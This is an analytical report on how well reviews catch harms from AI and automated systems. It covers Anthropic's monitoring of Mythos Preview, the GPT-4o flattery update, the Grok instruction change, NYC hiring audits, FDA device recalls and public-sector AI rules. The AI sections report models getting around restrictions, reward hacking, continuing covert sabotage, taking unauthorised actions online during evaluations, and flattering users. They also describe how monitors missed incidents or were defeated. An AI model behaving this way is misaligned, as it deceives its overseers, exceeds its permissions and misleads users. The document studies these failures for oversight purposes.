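If a behaviour occurs in a share *r* of cases, reviewers need about 3 ÷ *r* independent cases for a 95% chance of seeing it, by the same arithmetic as for planted problems. The table applies this to the rates that Anthropic's monitoring found in earlier versions of Mythos Preview.

| Behaviour | Reported rate | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
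|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get around restrictions | Under 0.01% of responses | More than 30,000 |
| Clearly dishonest behaviour | Under 0.0002% of responses | More than 1.5 million |
| Clear attempts to cover up wrongdoing | Under one in a million coding sessions | More than 3 million |

These figures assume that the reported rates are accurate and that reviewers recognise the behaviour every time they see it. If the monitoring missed some cases, the true rates are higher and reviewers would need fewer tests. They would need more if they sometimes failed to recognise the behaviour.

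Anthropic's whole alignment assessment, of which the 24-hour review was a small part, generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts. A random sample of 100,000 sessions would have about a 10% chance of containing a behaviour that occurs once in a million sessions. A review of that size could not have ruled out the rarest behaviours by sampling ordinary use.

Reviewers can do much better at finding attempts to get around restrictions if they know what provokes them. Mythos Preview made such attempts most often when it lacked the access it needed for a job or when a fault blocked its work. Testers can create both conditions on purpose, and running several thousand impossible or obstructed tasks inside the real tools might have revealed a good deal of this behaviour in a day.

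This is partly hindsight, but there was already a hint in training, where the model had occasionally got around network restrictions to download material that made its task easier. It tried in about 0.05% of all training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Anthropic may not have had the full figures by February, but it had seen loosely similar behaviour in training and found it somewhat worrying. It didn't know whether the behaviour would carry over to real work.

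### Problems caught and fixed

One review of Mythos Preview during training did work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February, staff noticed the model had started leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Both were signs of reward hacking. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a version of the model that hadn't learned these habits, and changed the training tasks so that it wouldn't learn them again.

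In this case the staff found the problem and the company directly addressed its cause. But the remedy removed only two bad behaviors, and the tendency behind them remained: later versions of the same model still took reckless shortcuts.

Anthropic made a larger repair in April. Much of a model's training takes place in environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. A model can learn to cheat if an environment rewards cheating or can't be solved honestly. Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, so it froze all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt the review process. Staff flagged over 10% of the environments then in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

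That figure is evidence for the new review and against the old one, since the flawed environments had already entered production.

Anthropic then tested whether such flaws matter. It trained a model on 80 real environments that a model had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other computer systems and tampered with its own scoring. Before this training, the model did not misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

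This experiment is better evidence for a review than most companies offer, because it compares a model with and without the problem that reviewers are supposed to remove. It supports the claim that removing flawed environments can reduce harm. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the experiment trained the model on a higher concentration of flawed tasks than a normal training run, which mixes them with many sound ones. A fairer test would train two otherwise identical models on the normal mix, one with the flagged environments and one without.

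Government testers have also prompted fixes. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The American testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of the agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. British testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards after government testers found a general method of getting past them, instead of patching that one weakness.

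Security flaws like these are well suited to review because the tester can demonstrate the attack, the company can change the software, and the tester can try again. They can check whether the repair worked without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. A finding about a model's character is much harder to settle this way, because training that removes a behaviour in one setting can leave it intact in another.

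### Warnings that changed little

In April 2025, OpenAI had a warning before it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model excessively flattering, and it praised poor ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

In its account that May, OpenAI said some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the formal evaluations and a small user trial looked good, so OpenAI launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision. It also had no launch test for flattery, so there was no score or threshold to support the testers' concern.

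The user trial was poorly suited to finding this problem. People often like flattery, so a flattering model can score better in a trial that measures whether they like the answers. More users would have made the measurement more precise but no better at detecting the harm.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good. Whether this helps depends on how often testers are suspicious of harmless updates. If they suspect half of them, OpenAI will either delay many launches needlessly or start ignoring the rule. It could measure the rate of false alarms by recording every such warning before launch, along with the decision and what happened afterwards.

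Human reviewers at Anthropic also dismissed warnings as false alarms when automated monitors flagged some training environments as flawed, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A better monitor would not have helped with those environments. Anthropic is instead tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Software can also discard a correct warning. In the system Anthropic described in April for monitoring internal use, an AI monitor flagged about 1% of the traffic it checked, and a second stage discarded 95% of those flags. About 30 summaries a week then reached a researcher. Some filter is necessary because people can't read everything an AI monitor flags. But Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, and the second stage did not pass on either incident, though the first stage had flagged both. Anthropic thinks this was probably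 because the filter emphasised more serious risks.

A company that published only the first stage's detection rate would count both deletions as successes, even though the warning did nothing for the people who lost their computing jobs on the cluster. Anthropic tested the second stage separately by adding five suspicious transcripts to a day's traffic, and four reached the end. The test is useful, but five transcripts is a very small sample.

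Another warning about Mythos Preview is harder to classify. An outside partner gave the model a research project whose earlier steps contained small acts of sabotage. The model continued the sabotage more than twice as often as its predecessor did. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, identify the partner as the UK AI Security Institute and stress that most of this sabotage was covert.

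Anthropic called the result material but not directly applicable to the dangers it was assessing, because the testers had written the earlier bad steps themselves. This is a fair objection to using the result as an estimate of everyday behaviour, but a weaker reason to disregard it, since a model may take over work that another agent has already corrupted. Anthropic went ahead with a limited release and advised its partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause hard-to-reverse damage.

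### Work that never went through the review

On May 14, 2025, someone changed the instructions for how xAI's chatbot Grok replies to users on the social network X. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI stated that the change was unauthorised and had circumvented its existing review process for changes to the instructions. It promised to publish the instructions, set up round-the-clock monitoring, and add checks to prevent employees from changing the instructions without review.

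A more thorough review of the model before release would have made no difference, because the model had not changed. As with the unapproved change at Amazon, prevention requires software that blocks any change without a recorded approval. xAI's promise of extra checks suggests that its earlier process relied too much on employees choosing to follow it.

A company can also bypass a review board it shares with another company. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first disputed the report. A joint board can protect people only if both companies wait for its decision, and OpenAI's own release controls may not stop a partner that already has the model.

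Gaps in coverage can also be accidental and last a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. The software that blocks help with biological weapons did not run on the 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026. That number is a poor measure of the danger, since nearly all of the chats may have been harmless. Tests of the filter's accuracy could not have revealed that it was off, but a simple count of the conversations passing through it could have.

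thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other disclosures from the same document, including an instance of unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources. Each gap of this kind reduces the coverage term in the prevention formula, and a company that tests only the items that reach its reviewers will overlook it.

The most serious gap involved safety tests. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It initially reported three incidents and later described four. One outside partner had built all the evaluations. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The models were also running without their usual cyber safeguards, which is normal in such tests.

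Anthropic had spent the spring improving its checks on training and on employees' use of its models, but it generally examined only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished. It started the investigation that found the incidents after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. Without that disclosure, the incidents might have gone unnoticed for longer.

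A review can therefore cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. The formula for prevented harm leaves this out, so a company should subtract any damage its tests cause before claiming a benefit. Such damage is more likely in these tests because they reward persistence, remove safeguards and may run thousands of times.

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and set new conditions before resuming them. By default, test environments must have no internet access, and evaluators must verify this before each evaluation. A monitor must stop any run that goes beyond its permitted scope. Evaluators should tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that it has no connection, since a model wrongly told it is offline may treat real systems as part of the exercise. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, because a model facing an impossible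 task tends to look for other ways to complete it.

These measures fit the July incidents well, but one of them, the check for accidental internet connections, would not have prevented a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4. Its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Preventing the harm would have required a monitor that recognised when the model was exceeding its permission and stopped it in time.

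### What reviewers could have seen before release

Testers could have found some of these problems in advance with ordinary effort. They could have measured GPT-4o's flattery by asking it to judge bad ideas from enthusiastic users. A connection check could have found the open internet link in the July evaluations before any model ran. Testers could probably also have detected Mythos Preview's tendency to work around obstacles, at least in its more common forms.

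Reviewers could not have caught some other problems before release. They can't detect a change that someone makes to a finished model's instructions months later, as happened with Grok. A behaviour that occurs once in a million sessions, with no known trigger, will usually appear first in real use. So will harms that depend on how thousands of people come to rely on a product.

Lists of incidents can't show what proportion of harms falls into each group. The Agent Incident Registry contains failures that got past whatever checks existed. Problems that a review stopped before release rarely enter such a list, so a reader could easily conclude that reviews catch nothing. Lists of review findings have the opposite bias, because they contain only what reviewers caught.

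Publicly reported incidents also tend to involve harms that are easy to notice. The owner of a deleted database will notice and complain, but someone who follows subtly bad advice from a chatbot may never find out it was bad, and no registry will record it. A review aimed at the most frequently reported incidents would therefore miss harms that are harder to notice, even if they were more common.

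A company can roughly estimate what share of serious problems its reviewers caught by combining both kinds of record. Suppose reviewers found 30 serious problems before release and another 10 came to light afterwards (invented numbers). The reviewers caught at most 75% of the serious problems, and only half if there are 20 more that nobody has noticed yet. The estimate is meaningful only if the company defines "serious" the same way before and after release, and it should fall over time as more problems surface.

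Verma and Tkeshelashvili, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, conclude from the Mythos Preview case that testing before release should no longer be the main means of control. They want developers to release models in stages, monitor them live, handle incidents well and renew permission regularly. They also note that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. If models behave better when they suspect a test, real use provides evidence about their behaviour that tests cannot.

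The Mythos Preview record supports much of this argument. Monitored use revealed what the 24-hour review had missed, and Anthropic was able to change the training before wider release. But this monitoring examines actions after they happen, so it is safest when somebody can undo them. Anthropic could restart its evaluations and take down a public page, but it could not recover model weights once a thief had copied them.

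This gives the short review a clearer purpose than a general search for misalignment. Before internal use, reviewers could focus on irreversible actions, such as theft of the weights, and leave recoverable mistakes to monitoring. The 24-hour review did test for that theft, but once the model passed, all internal uses were allowed at once, even though the tests had covered only some of them. Anthropic could have allowed short supervised sessions first and long unsupervised ones later.

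Live monitoring can also be evaded. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's system, and the best human-devised strategy got past it nearly every time. Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview would be unlikely to exploit such weaknesses without being told about them. Even if that is true, a later model might, so a company that relies on monitoring has to repeat the attack tests as its models improve.

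### How far to trust companies' own accounts

Companies naturally describe a problem they found and fixed as a success for their safety process. In the incidents with Mythos Preview, the 24-hour review failed, though in several of them the monitoring that followed worked. A company that reported only the monitoring results could present the same incidents as evidence that its safeguards worked.

The absence of a harm does not show that a review prevented it. Anthropic suspects that its heavy investment in checking training environments may have prevented more severe incidents. Its experiment with 80 flawed environments makes this plausible, but the company has no record of what its real models would have done without the checks. In an earlier risk update, Anthropic said that its screening of environments had caught numerous problems and missed others, but that it had not otherwise measured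 how effective the screening was.

Overall risk ratings can hide failures in a different way. On July 24, 2026, Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Opus 5 as very low. Six days later it disclosed the evaluation incidents. In September, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents. Anthropic was right to revise the rating, but the earlier ratings had relied on reviews that did not anticipate the incidents. A rating of "very low" is therefore a judgment that new evidence can overturn within weeks.

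A rating can rest on less evidence than a long document suggests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's claim that its models up to Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. Because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the models, the claim rested primarily on a survey of 16 employees. The employees knew the work, so they may well have been right, but they were a small group judging their employer's product.

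Outside readers can find weaknesses like this when a company publishes its reasoning. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for example, compares the card with earlier ones and with documents from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable they are. But outside readers work from what the company chose to write, so they can't discover an incident its monitoring missed or a warning that nobody put in the report.

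How these cases became public also affects which failures are on record. Millions of people could see GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's strange replies, so OpenAI and xAI had to explain them. The press revealed the test in India. Anthropic's evaluation incidents came to light after another company's disclosure prompted a search. When a manager overrules a reviewer and nothing goes wrong, no user complaint or press report reveals the decision. To find such cases, an outside evaluator would need the company's list of review findings from before each launch, including those it decided not to act on.

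## What legally required reviews achieved in hiring, medicine and public services

Most of the evidence on frontier model reviews comes from the companies that ran them. Some reviews of hiring software, medical devices and government systems have been required by law for longer, and outsiders can check more of the evidence on them.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. Since July 2023, companies may not use such a tool in the city unless they ensure that it has been audited for bias and give applicants the required notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must post a summary online. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation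 per day.

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose audit reports a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing the result and can keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. As a risk statement, the law identifies a harm and a measurement but not what should change after a bad result. It relies on publicity to make applicants choose differently and employers buy fairer tools. It also covers only sex and race or ethnicity, so the invented tool that passed over applicants older than fifty could get a perfect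 audit.

### Why a missing audit is hard to interpret

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

This doesn't mean that 95% of employers broke the law, because the law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule another conclusion. Two employers can use identical software and only one will need an audit, because the other gives more weight to interviews. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and applicants can't see how the employer weighs the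 score.

Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided its tool isn't covered. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit it is keeping private. It may have sent the notice by email, or posted the documents where the students didn't find them. Only some of these would break the law, and the researchers call the resulting uncertainty "null compliance".

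Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers needed an audit, so the 18 audits the students found don't establish the compliance rate. As a hypothetical example, 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 employers used a covered tool, but only 9% if 200 did.

The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but kept them out of hiring for New York City jobs to comply with the law. The law seems to have changed that company's behaviour, but we can't tell whether its hiring became fairer, because people making the same decisions can also discriminate and the law doesn't require audits of them.

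### What the published audits contain

Nearly all the published results Wright and colleagues found looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Employers have a reason to publish selectively. The researchers calculated that ignoring the law costs an employer at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more, and a bad audit would help the plaintiff. In a companion study, several auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

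*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger set of 116 audits published by November 2024. Of these, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The 13 distinct reports in the earlier study had about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had a 2.3% chance (nine in 386) of falling below 0.8, about half of such reports would contain at least one low ratio. Ratios from the same tool aren't independent, so this estimate is rough, but it shows why a single low ratio is weak evidence of discrimination, especially for a small group of applicants. If a law required a ratio of at least 0.8 for every group, many tools would fail by chance.

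Missing data can also hide a real problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. In an invented example, a tool advances 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 90 of 200 Black applicants, so the ratio of the Black applicants' rate to the white applicants' rate is 0.9. The race of another 100 applicants is unknown. If all 100 were Black and the tool rejected them, the true rate for Black applicants would be 90 out of 300 and the ratio would be 0.6. If all were Black and the tool advanced them, the ratio would be about 1.27.

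Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that gave the number of unknown applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They consider it unlikely that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. Under a milder assumption, the share fell to 28%. Either way, an employer with a good published ratio may not know whether its tool meets the four-fifths rule.

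Some audits had little connection to the employer's own hiring. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can post an audit based mostly on other companies' applicants. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data instead. At least one audit gave made-up applicants scores from a random number generator, so it could not show how the tool treats real people.

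### Enforcement in New York

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and staff misrouted 75% of them, so they never reached the responsible department. This was a serious fault because the department relied mainly on complaints to find violations. Rejected applicants also often don't know that software was involved, so a low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers are complying.

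The auditors also rechecked 32 companies' published audits that the department had already reviewed. The department had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential ones. If all 17 were real and included the department's one, the department had caught about 6% of the problems at best. Department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

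The department accepted most of the recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Those two measures could help with null compliance, because an inspector who watches recruiters use a tool can judge whether the law applies to it.

Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

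More enforcement should produce more and better audits, but that would not show that discrimination had fallen. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers could not tell whether the law was reducing or increasing discrimination. The city could find out more by sending employers matched pairs of applications before and after an audit leads to changes.

### Medical devices and their recalls

Premarket review of medical devices is a blocking review, since a company generally can't sell a device that needs FDA clearance until the FDA clears it. The FDA also publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised, so researchers know how many went through the review. Nobody knows the equivalent number for hiring tools in New York.

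An AI medical device can give a wrong measurement or miss a diagnosis. But the usual US route to market, called 510(k), mainly requires the company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. It doesn't require a prospective study, which follows new patients under a plan set in advance. The older device may itself have reached the market through equivalence, so a long chain of devices can rest on little clinical evidence. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* describes this gap between clearance and testing.

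Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 cleared devices to the FDA's recall database. They found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of them. About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

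In medicine, a recall can mean repairing a product or issuing a warning about it, as well as removing it from use. The federal health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

After adjusting for several other factors, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In a hypothetical example where 4% of devices with reported validation were recalled, odds 2.8 times as high would mean a recall for about 10% of the others.

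### What the recall studies can show

The study found an association between missing clinical tests and recalls, which does not prove that the FDA could prevent most of those extra recalls by requiring tests. Companies that skip clinical tests may also write worse software. Devices without tests may be of a different kind, or hospitals may use them more, which gives staff more chances to notice a fault. The study relied on public FDA summaries, so some devices counted as unvalidated may have had tests that the summaries left out.

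These figures are hard to interpret. For example, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early. Larger companies may also sell more units and have more staff looking for faults, so part of the difference may reflect better detection.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled by August 2024.

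| Clinical performance study | Devices | Devices recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

The raw difference is threefold, similar to the difference in the earlier study. This is only limited confirmation because the two studies cover many of the same devices and recalls.

The difference shrinks when the researchers account for other features. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, their model estimates a 3.7% risk of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. For devices with missing information, the hazard, or rate of recall over time, was 1.39 times as high as for devices with a study. The 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no increase. There was a larger difference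 between devices that combined software with hardware, which had a recall rate of 12.1%, and software alone, which had a rate of 2.1%.

The adjusted figures may understate the benefit of testing, though, because the model also adjusts for problems that users and manufacturers reported after a device went on sale. If a lack of testing leads to problems, and problems lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The raw comparison probably overstates the benefit because it ignores every other difference between the devices.

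Even if testing explained the whole raw gap, a clinical study for each of the 218 devices without one would have prevented about 11 of the 43 recalls. That could still be worthwhile if the faults were dangerous. But recalls are a proxy for harm to patients. A scanner that misses slightly more tumours than it should may never be recalled, while a minor fault that the company fixes quickly may count as a recall.

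This evidence is a good reason to test the requirement properly, for instance by introducing it for some types of device before others. Lee and colleagues also suggest clearances that expire unless the company confirms its device's performance. Such clearances would let patients use a promising device while evidence is still being gathered, but would protect them only if the FDA is willing to withdraw a device that doctors already rely on.

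### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

A company normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement is awkward for AI, which developers may want to retrain several times a year. In December 2022, Congress allowed "predetermined change control plans", which the FDA reviews together with the device. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without another submission.

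Under the FDA's guidance, a plan describes the intended changes, how the company will test and introduce them, and their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the updated version detects at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans (an invented figure) and raises no more false alarms than before. If an update fails, the company can't release it under the plan.

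A good plan is close to a complete risk statement, because the company and the FDA agree beforehand on the test and the result that blocks an update. The plan protects patients only while the test remains suitable. If the company keeps tuning its software against the same scans, the score can rise while performance in hospitals stays the same or gets worse. The company runs the test itself, and the FDA doesn't check each result before the update reaches patients.

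These plans may also make recall figures harder to compare over time. Lee and colleagues counted software updates only if they were labelled as recalls. If companies increasingly fix small faults through routine updates, recalls could fall even though devices have just as many faults when they go on sale.

### Government use of AI in the United States

Since April 2025, memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. The agency must test the system before use, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. People affected should have a way to appeal.

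Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put the practices in place, and under the memorandum they must stop using high-impact systems that don't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, but the agency must report waivers to OMB.

On paper this is stronger than Local Law 144, because an agency has to stop using a system that fails to meet the requirements. But the phrase "principal basis" causes a similar problem. An agency can decide that a caseworker's judgment matters more than the software's score, which would take the system out of the high-impact category. The memorandum limits this somewhat by listing uses that it presumes to be high-impact. Still, an agency with no waivers may have met every requirement, or it may have classified its riskiest systems as not high-impact.

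*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 earlier federal AI requirements. Some agencies may have met requirements without publishing evidence of it, so the rest can't be assumed to be failures. The requirements also predate the 2025 memorandum, so the finding doesn't show how agencies responded to the memorandum's deadline.

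Gaikwad and colleagues also compare the memorandum with the 2024 version it replaced. The new one kept human oversight, appeals and inventories of AI systems, but dropped the duties to notify people and let them opt out. This weakens the appeals, since someone who doesn't know that software influenced a decision is unlikely to challenge the software. North Carolina kept a duty to notify in its own framework for state agencies, but the framework gives residents no enforceable right.

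New York City also has gaps in how it checks its own systems. A State Comptroller audit found that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 (City & State, 2026). The city had begun a process for assessing AI risks, but some assessments were voluntary, and it relied on agencies to report which tools they used. A tool that an agency forgets to report may therefore go unassessed.

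### Canada's scoring system

Since 2020, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into use, and to publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire about the people affected, the data, how easily someone could reverse a decision, and what the department has done to reduce the risks.

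The answers produce a score and one of four impact levels, with stricter duties at higher levels. Systems at Levels I and II can make decisions without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Systems at Level II and above require peer review by outside or independent experts, and Level IV systems also need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

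This is better than a questionnaire that is only filed, because the answers determine what the department has to do next. But the department supplies those answers itself, which is a weakness. Level III begins above 50% of the maximum risk score, and a department that gets at least 80% of the available points for its safeguards has its risk score reduced by 15%. With that reduction, a system with a risk score of 55% (an invented example) would drop from Level III to Level II, and a person would no longer have to make the final decision.

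That reduction may be fair if the safeguards work, but a safeguard can be well documented and still be ineffective. Reviewers should therefore look most carefully at systems just below a threshold, especially those that the reduction brought below it.

Publication also does little for someone who wants to challenge a decision. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a study of Canada's federal AI register, a separate public list of systems, which says the register makes systems visible but doesn't let people contest them. Residents can't use it to correct a mistake in their own case.

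### The welfare model that Amsterdam dropped

Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to help decide which welfare applications needed closer investigation. The city wanted it to be fairer than the existing process and to avoid investigating people without good reason. In 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw jointly reconstructed what happened.

The city took many of the precautions that guidance on responsible AI recommends. Its developers chose a type of model whose scores they could explain, and left out nationality, gender and age as inputs. They tested it for bias, hired outside consultants and sought advice from a council that represents welfare recipients. Many members of that council opposed the project altogether.

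At first, the review worked as intended. The bias tests found that the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, even though it didn't use nationality. The developers changed the weights of the training examples to correct this, and the revised model looked much fairer when tested on past cases.

In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications for about three months. The model was biased again, but this time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project that November.

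New applicants can differ from those in old files, and a correction that balances errors in one set of cases may unbalance them in another. Error rates for small groups also vary a lot by chance, which may partly explain the reversal. The city could make its decision without knowing the cause, because it had promised a model that would be fairer and at least as useful, and the pilot had shown neither.

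Dropping the model protected applicants from its errors, but it didn't necessarily make the process fairer. Investigations were still chosen by caseworkers, who also make mistakes and can be biased. To know whether applicants were better off, the city would have to measure its caseworkers' wrongful investigations as carefully as it had measured the model's.

### Which reviews changed or stopped a system

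| Review | Documents produced | Change to a system | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City bias audits | 116 published audits found by November 2024 | One employer kept its tools out of city hiring | A missing audit makes use illegal, but a bad result doesn't |
| FDA device review | Public summaries of authorised devices | Approved plans limit later updates | The FDA can refuse clearance |
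| US federal practices | Inventories and impact assessments | Agencies must add missing safeguards | Agencies must stop systems that don't comply, unless they have a waiver |
| Canada's assessment | Published questionnaire results | The score can require a human decision | Level IV systems need ministers' approval |
| Amsterdam's checks and pilot | Bias tests and pilot results | Developers reweighted the training data | The city dropped the model |

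Amsterdam is the only one of these cases with a clear record of a review stopping a particular system because of how it performed. This doesn't show that the FDA's review is less effective, because the FDA's public list contains only devices that passed. The recall studies therefore measure what the FDA missed but not what it stopped. If the agency published refusals and withdrawn applications with the reasons, researchers could begin to estimate both.

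Amsterdam's pilot had advantages that the other reviews mostly lack. The city tested the model on current applicants and compared it with the caseworkers it was meant to help. It also ran the pilot before it depended on the software, when it could still stop fairly easily. In New York, an employer may have used a hiring tool for a year before anyone independent checks the tool's results for that employer's own applicants.

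New York could fix part of its problem without a new kind of audit by requiring every large employer to declare each year whether it uses software to rank or screen applicants. Employers would also have to explain any claim that a tool falls outside the law, and inspectors could check a random sample of the declarations. The city would then know which employers were required to have an audit, although a missing audit would still not prove discrimination.

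## Measuring delay and what the time buys

Amsterdam spent about three months testing its welfare model on real applications and learned enough to drop it. Another review could take just as long while the file sat unread for most of that time. Both would appear in a company's records as a three-month delay, so the length of the delay alone doesn't show whether the time was well spent.

### Working time and waiting time

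A company can record when each stage of a review starts and ends to separate working time, when somebody is testing or repairing the item, from waiting time, when nobody is. The figures below are invented.

| Stage | Days | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The file waits for a reviewer | 12 | Waiting |
| The reviewer tests the product | 2 | Working |
| The reviewer's questions wait for an answer | 4 | Waiting |
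| The team fixes a fault | 3 | Working |
| The repaired product waits for a second check | 8 | Waiting |
| The reviewer checks the repair | 1 | Working |

This review took 30 days, of which six were work and 24 were waiting. Halving the tests would save one day and might let faults through, while the company could reduce the waiting without weakening the review. DORA recommends that software teams track how long changes wait for approval, and suggests sorting the figures by risk.

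Review records can mislead in two ways. An average that covers only finished reviews leaves out those still open, which are often the slowest. The launch may also be waiting on something other than the review. If a review took 30 days but the product had to wait 20 days for a translated manual anyway, the review added only ten days.

Measures of delay should also count false holds. In the earlier example of 200 launches a year, the reviewers stopped 7 or 8 flawed launches and 38 harmless ones. If each hold lasts three weeks (another invented figure), the reviewers delay the harmless launches by a total of 114 weeks, or about 15 weeks for every flawed launch they stop.

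Projects that nobody submits are the hardest to count because they leave no record. A company could anonymously survey a random sample of teams about what they dropped or never proposed because of the review, and have someone outside the review judge whether those ideas were good. Some will have been bad, and deterring those is a benefit of the review. The employer that kept its hiring tools out of New York City may have protected applicants there from an unfair tool, or it may have kept them from being assessed by a fairer one.

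### Why queues grow so quickly

Most of the waiting usually comes from a queue, and a simple formula gives its average length:

**average wait = review time × load ÷ (1 − load)**

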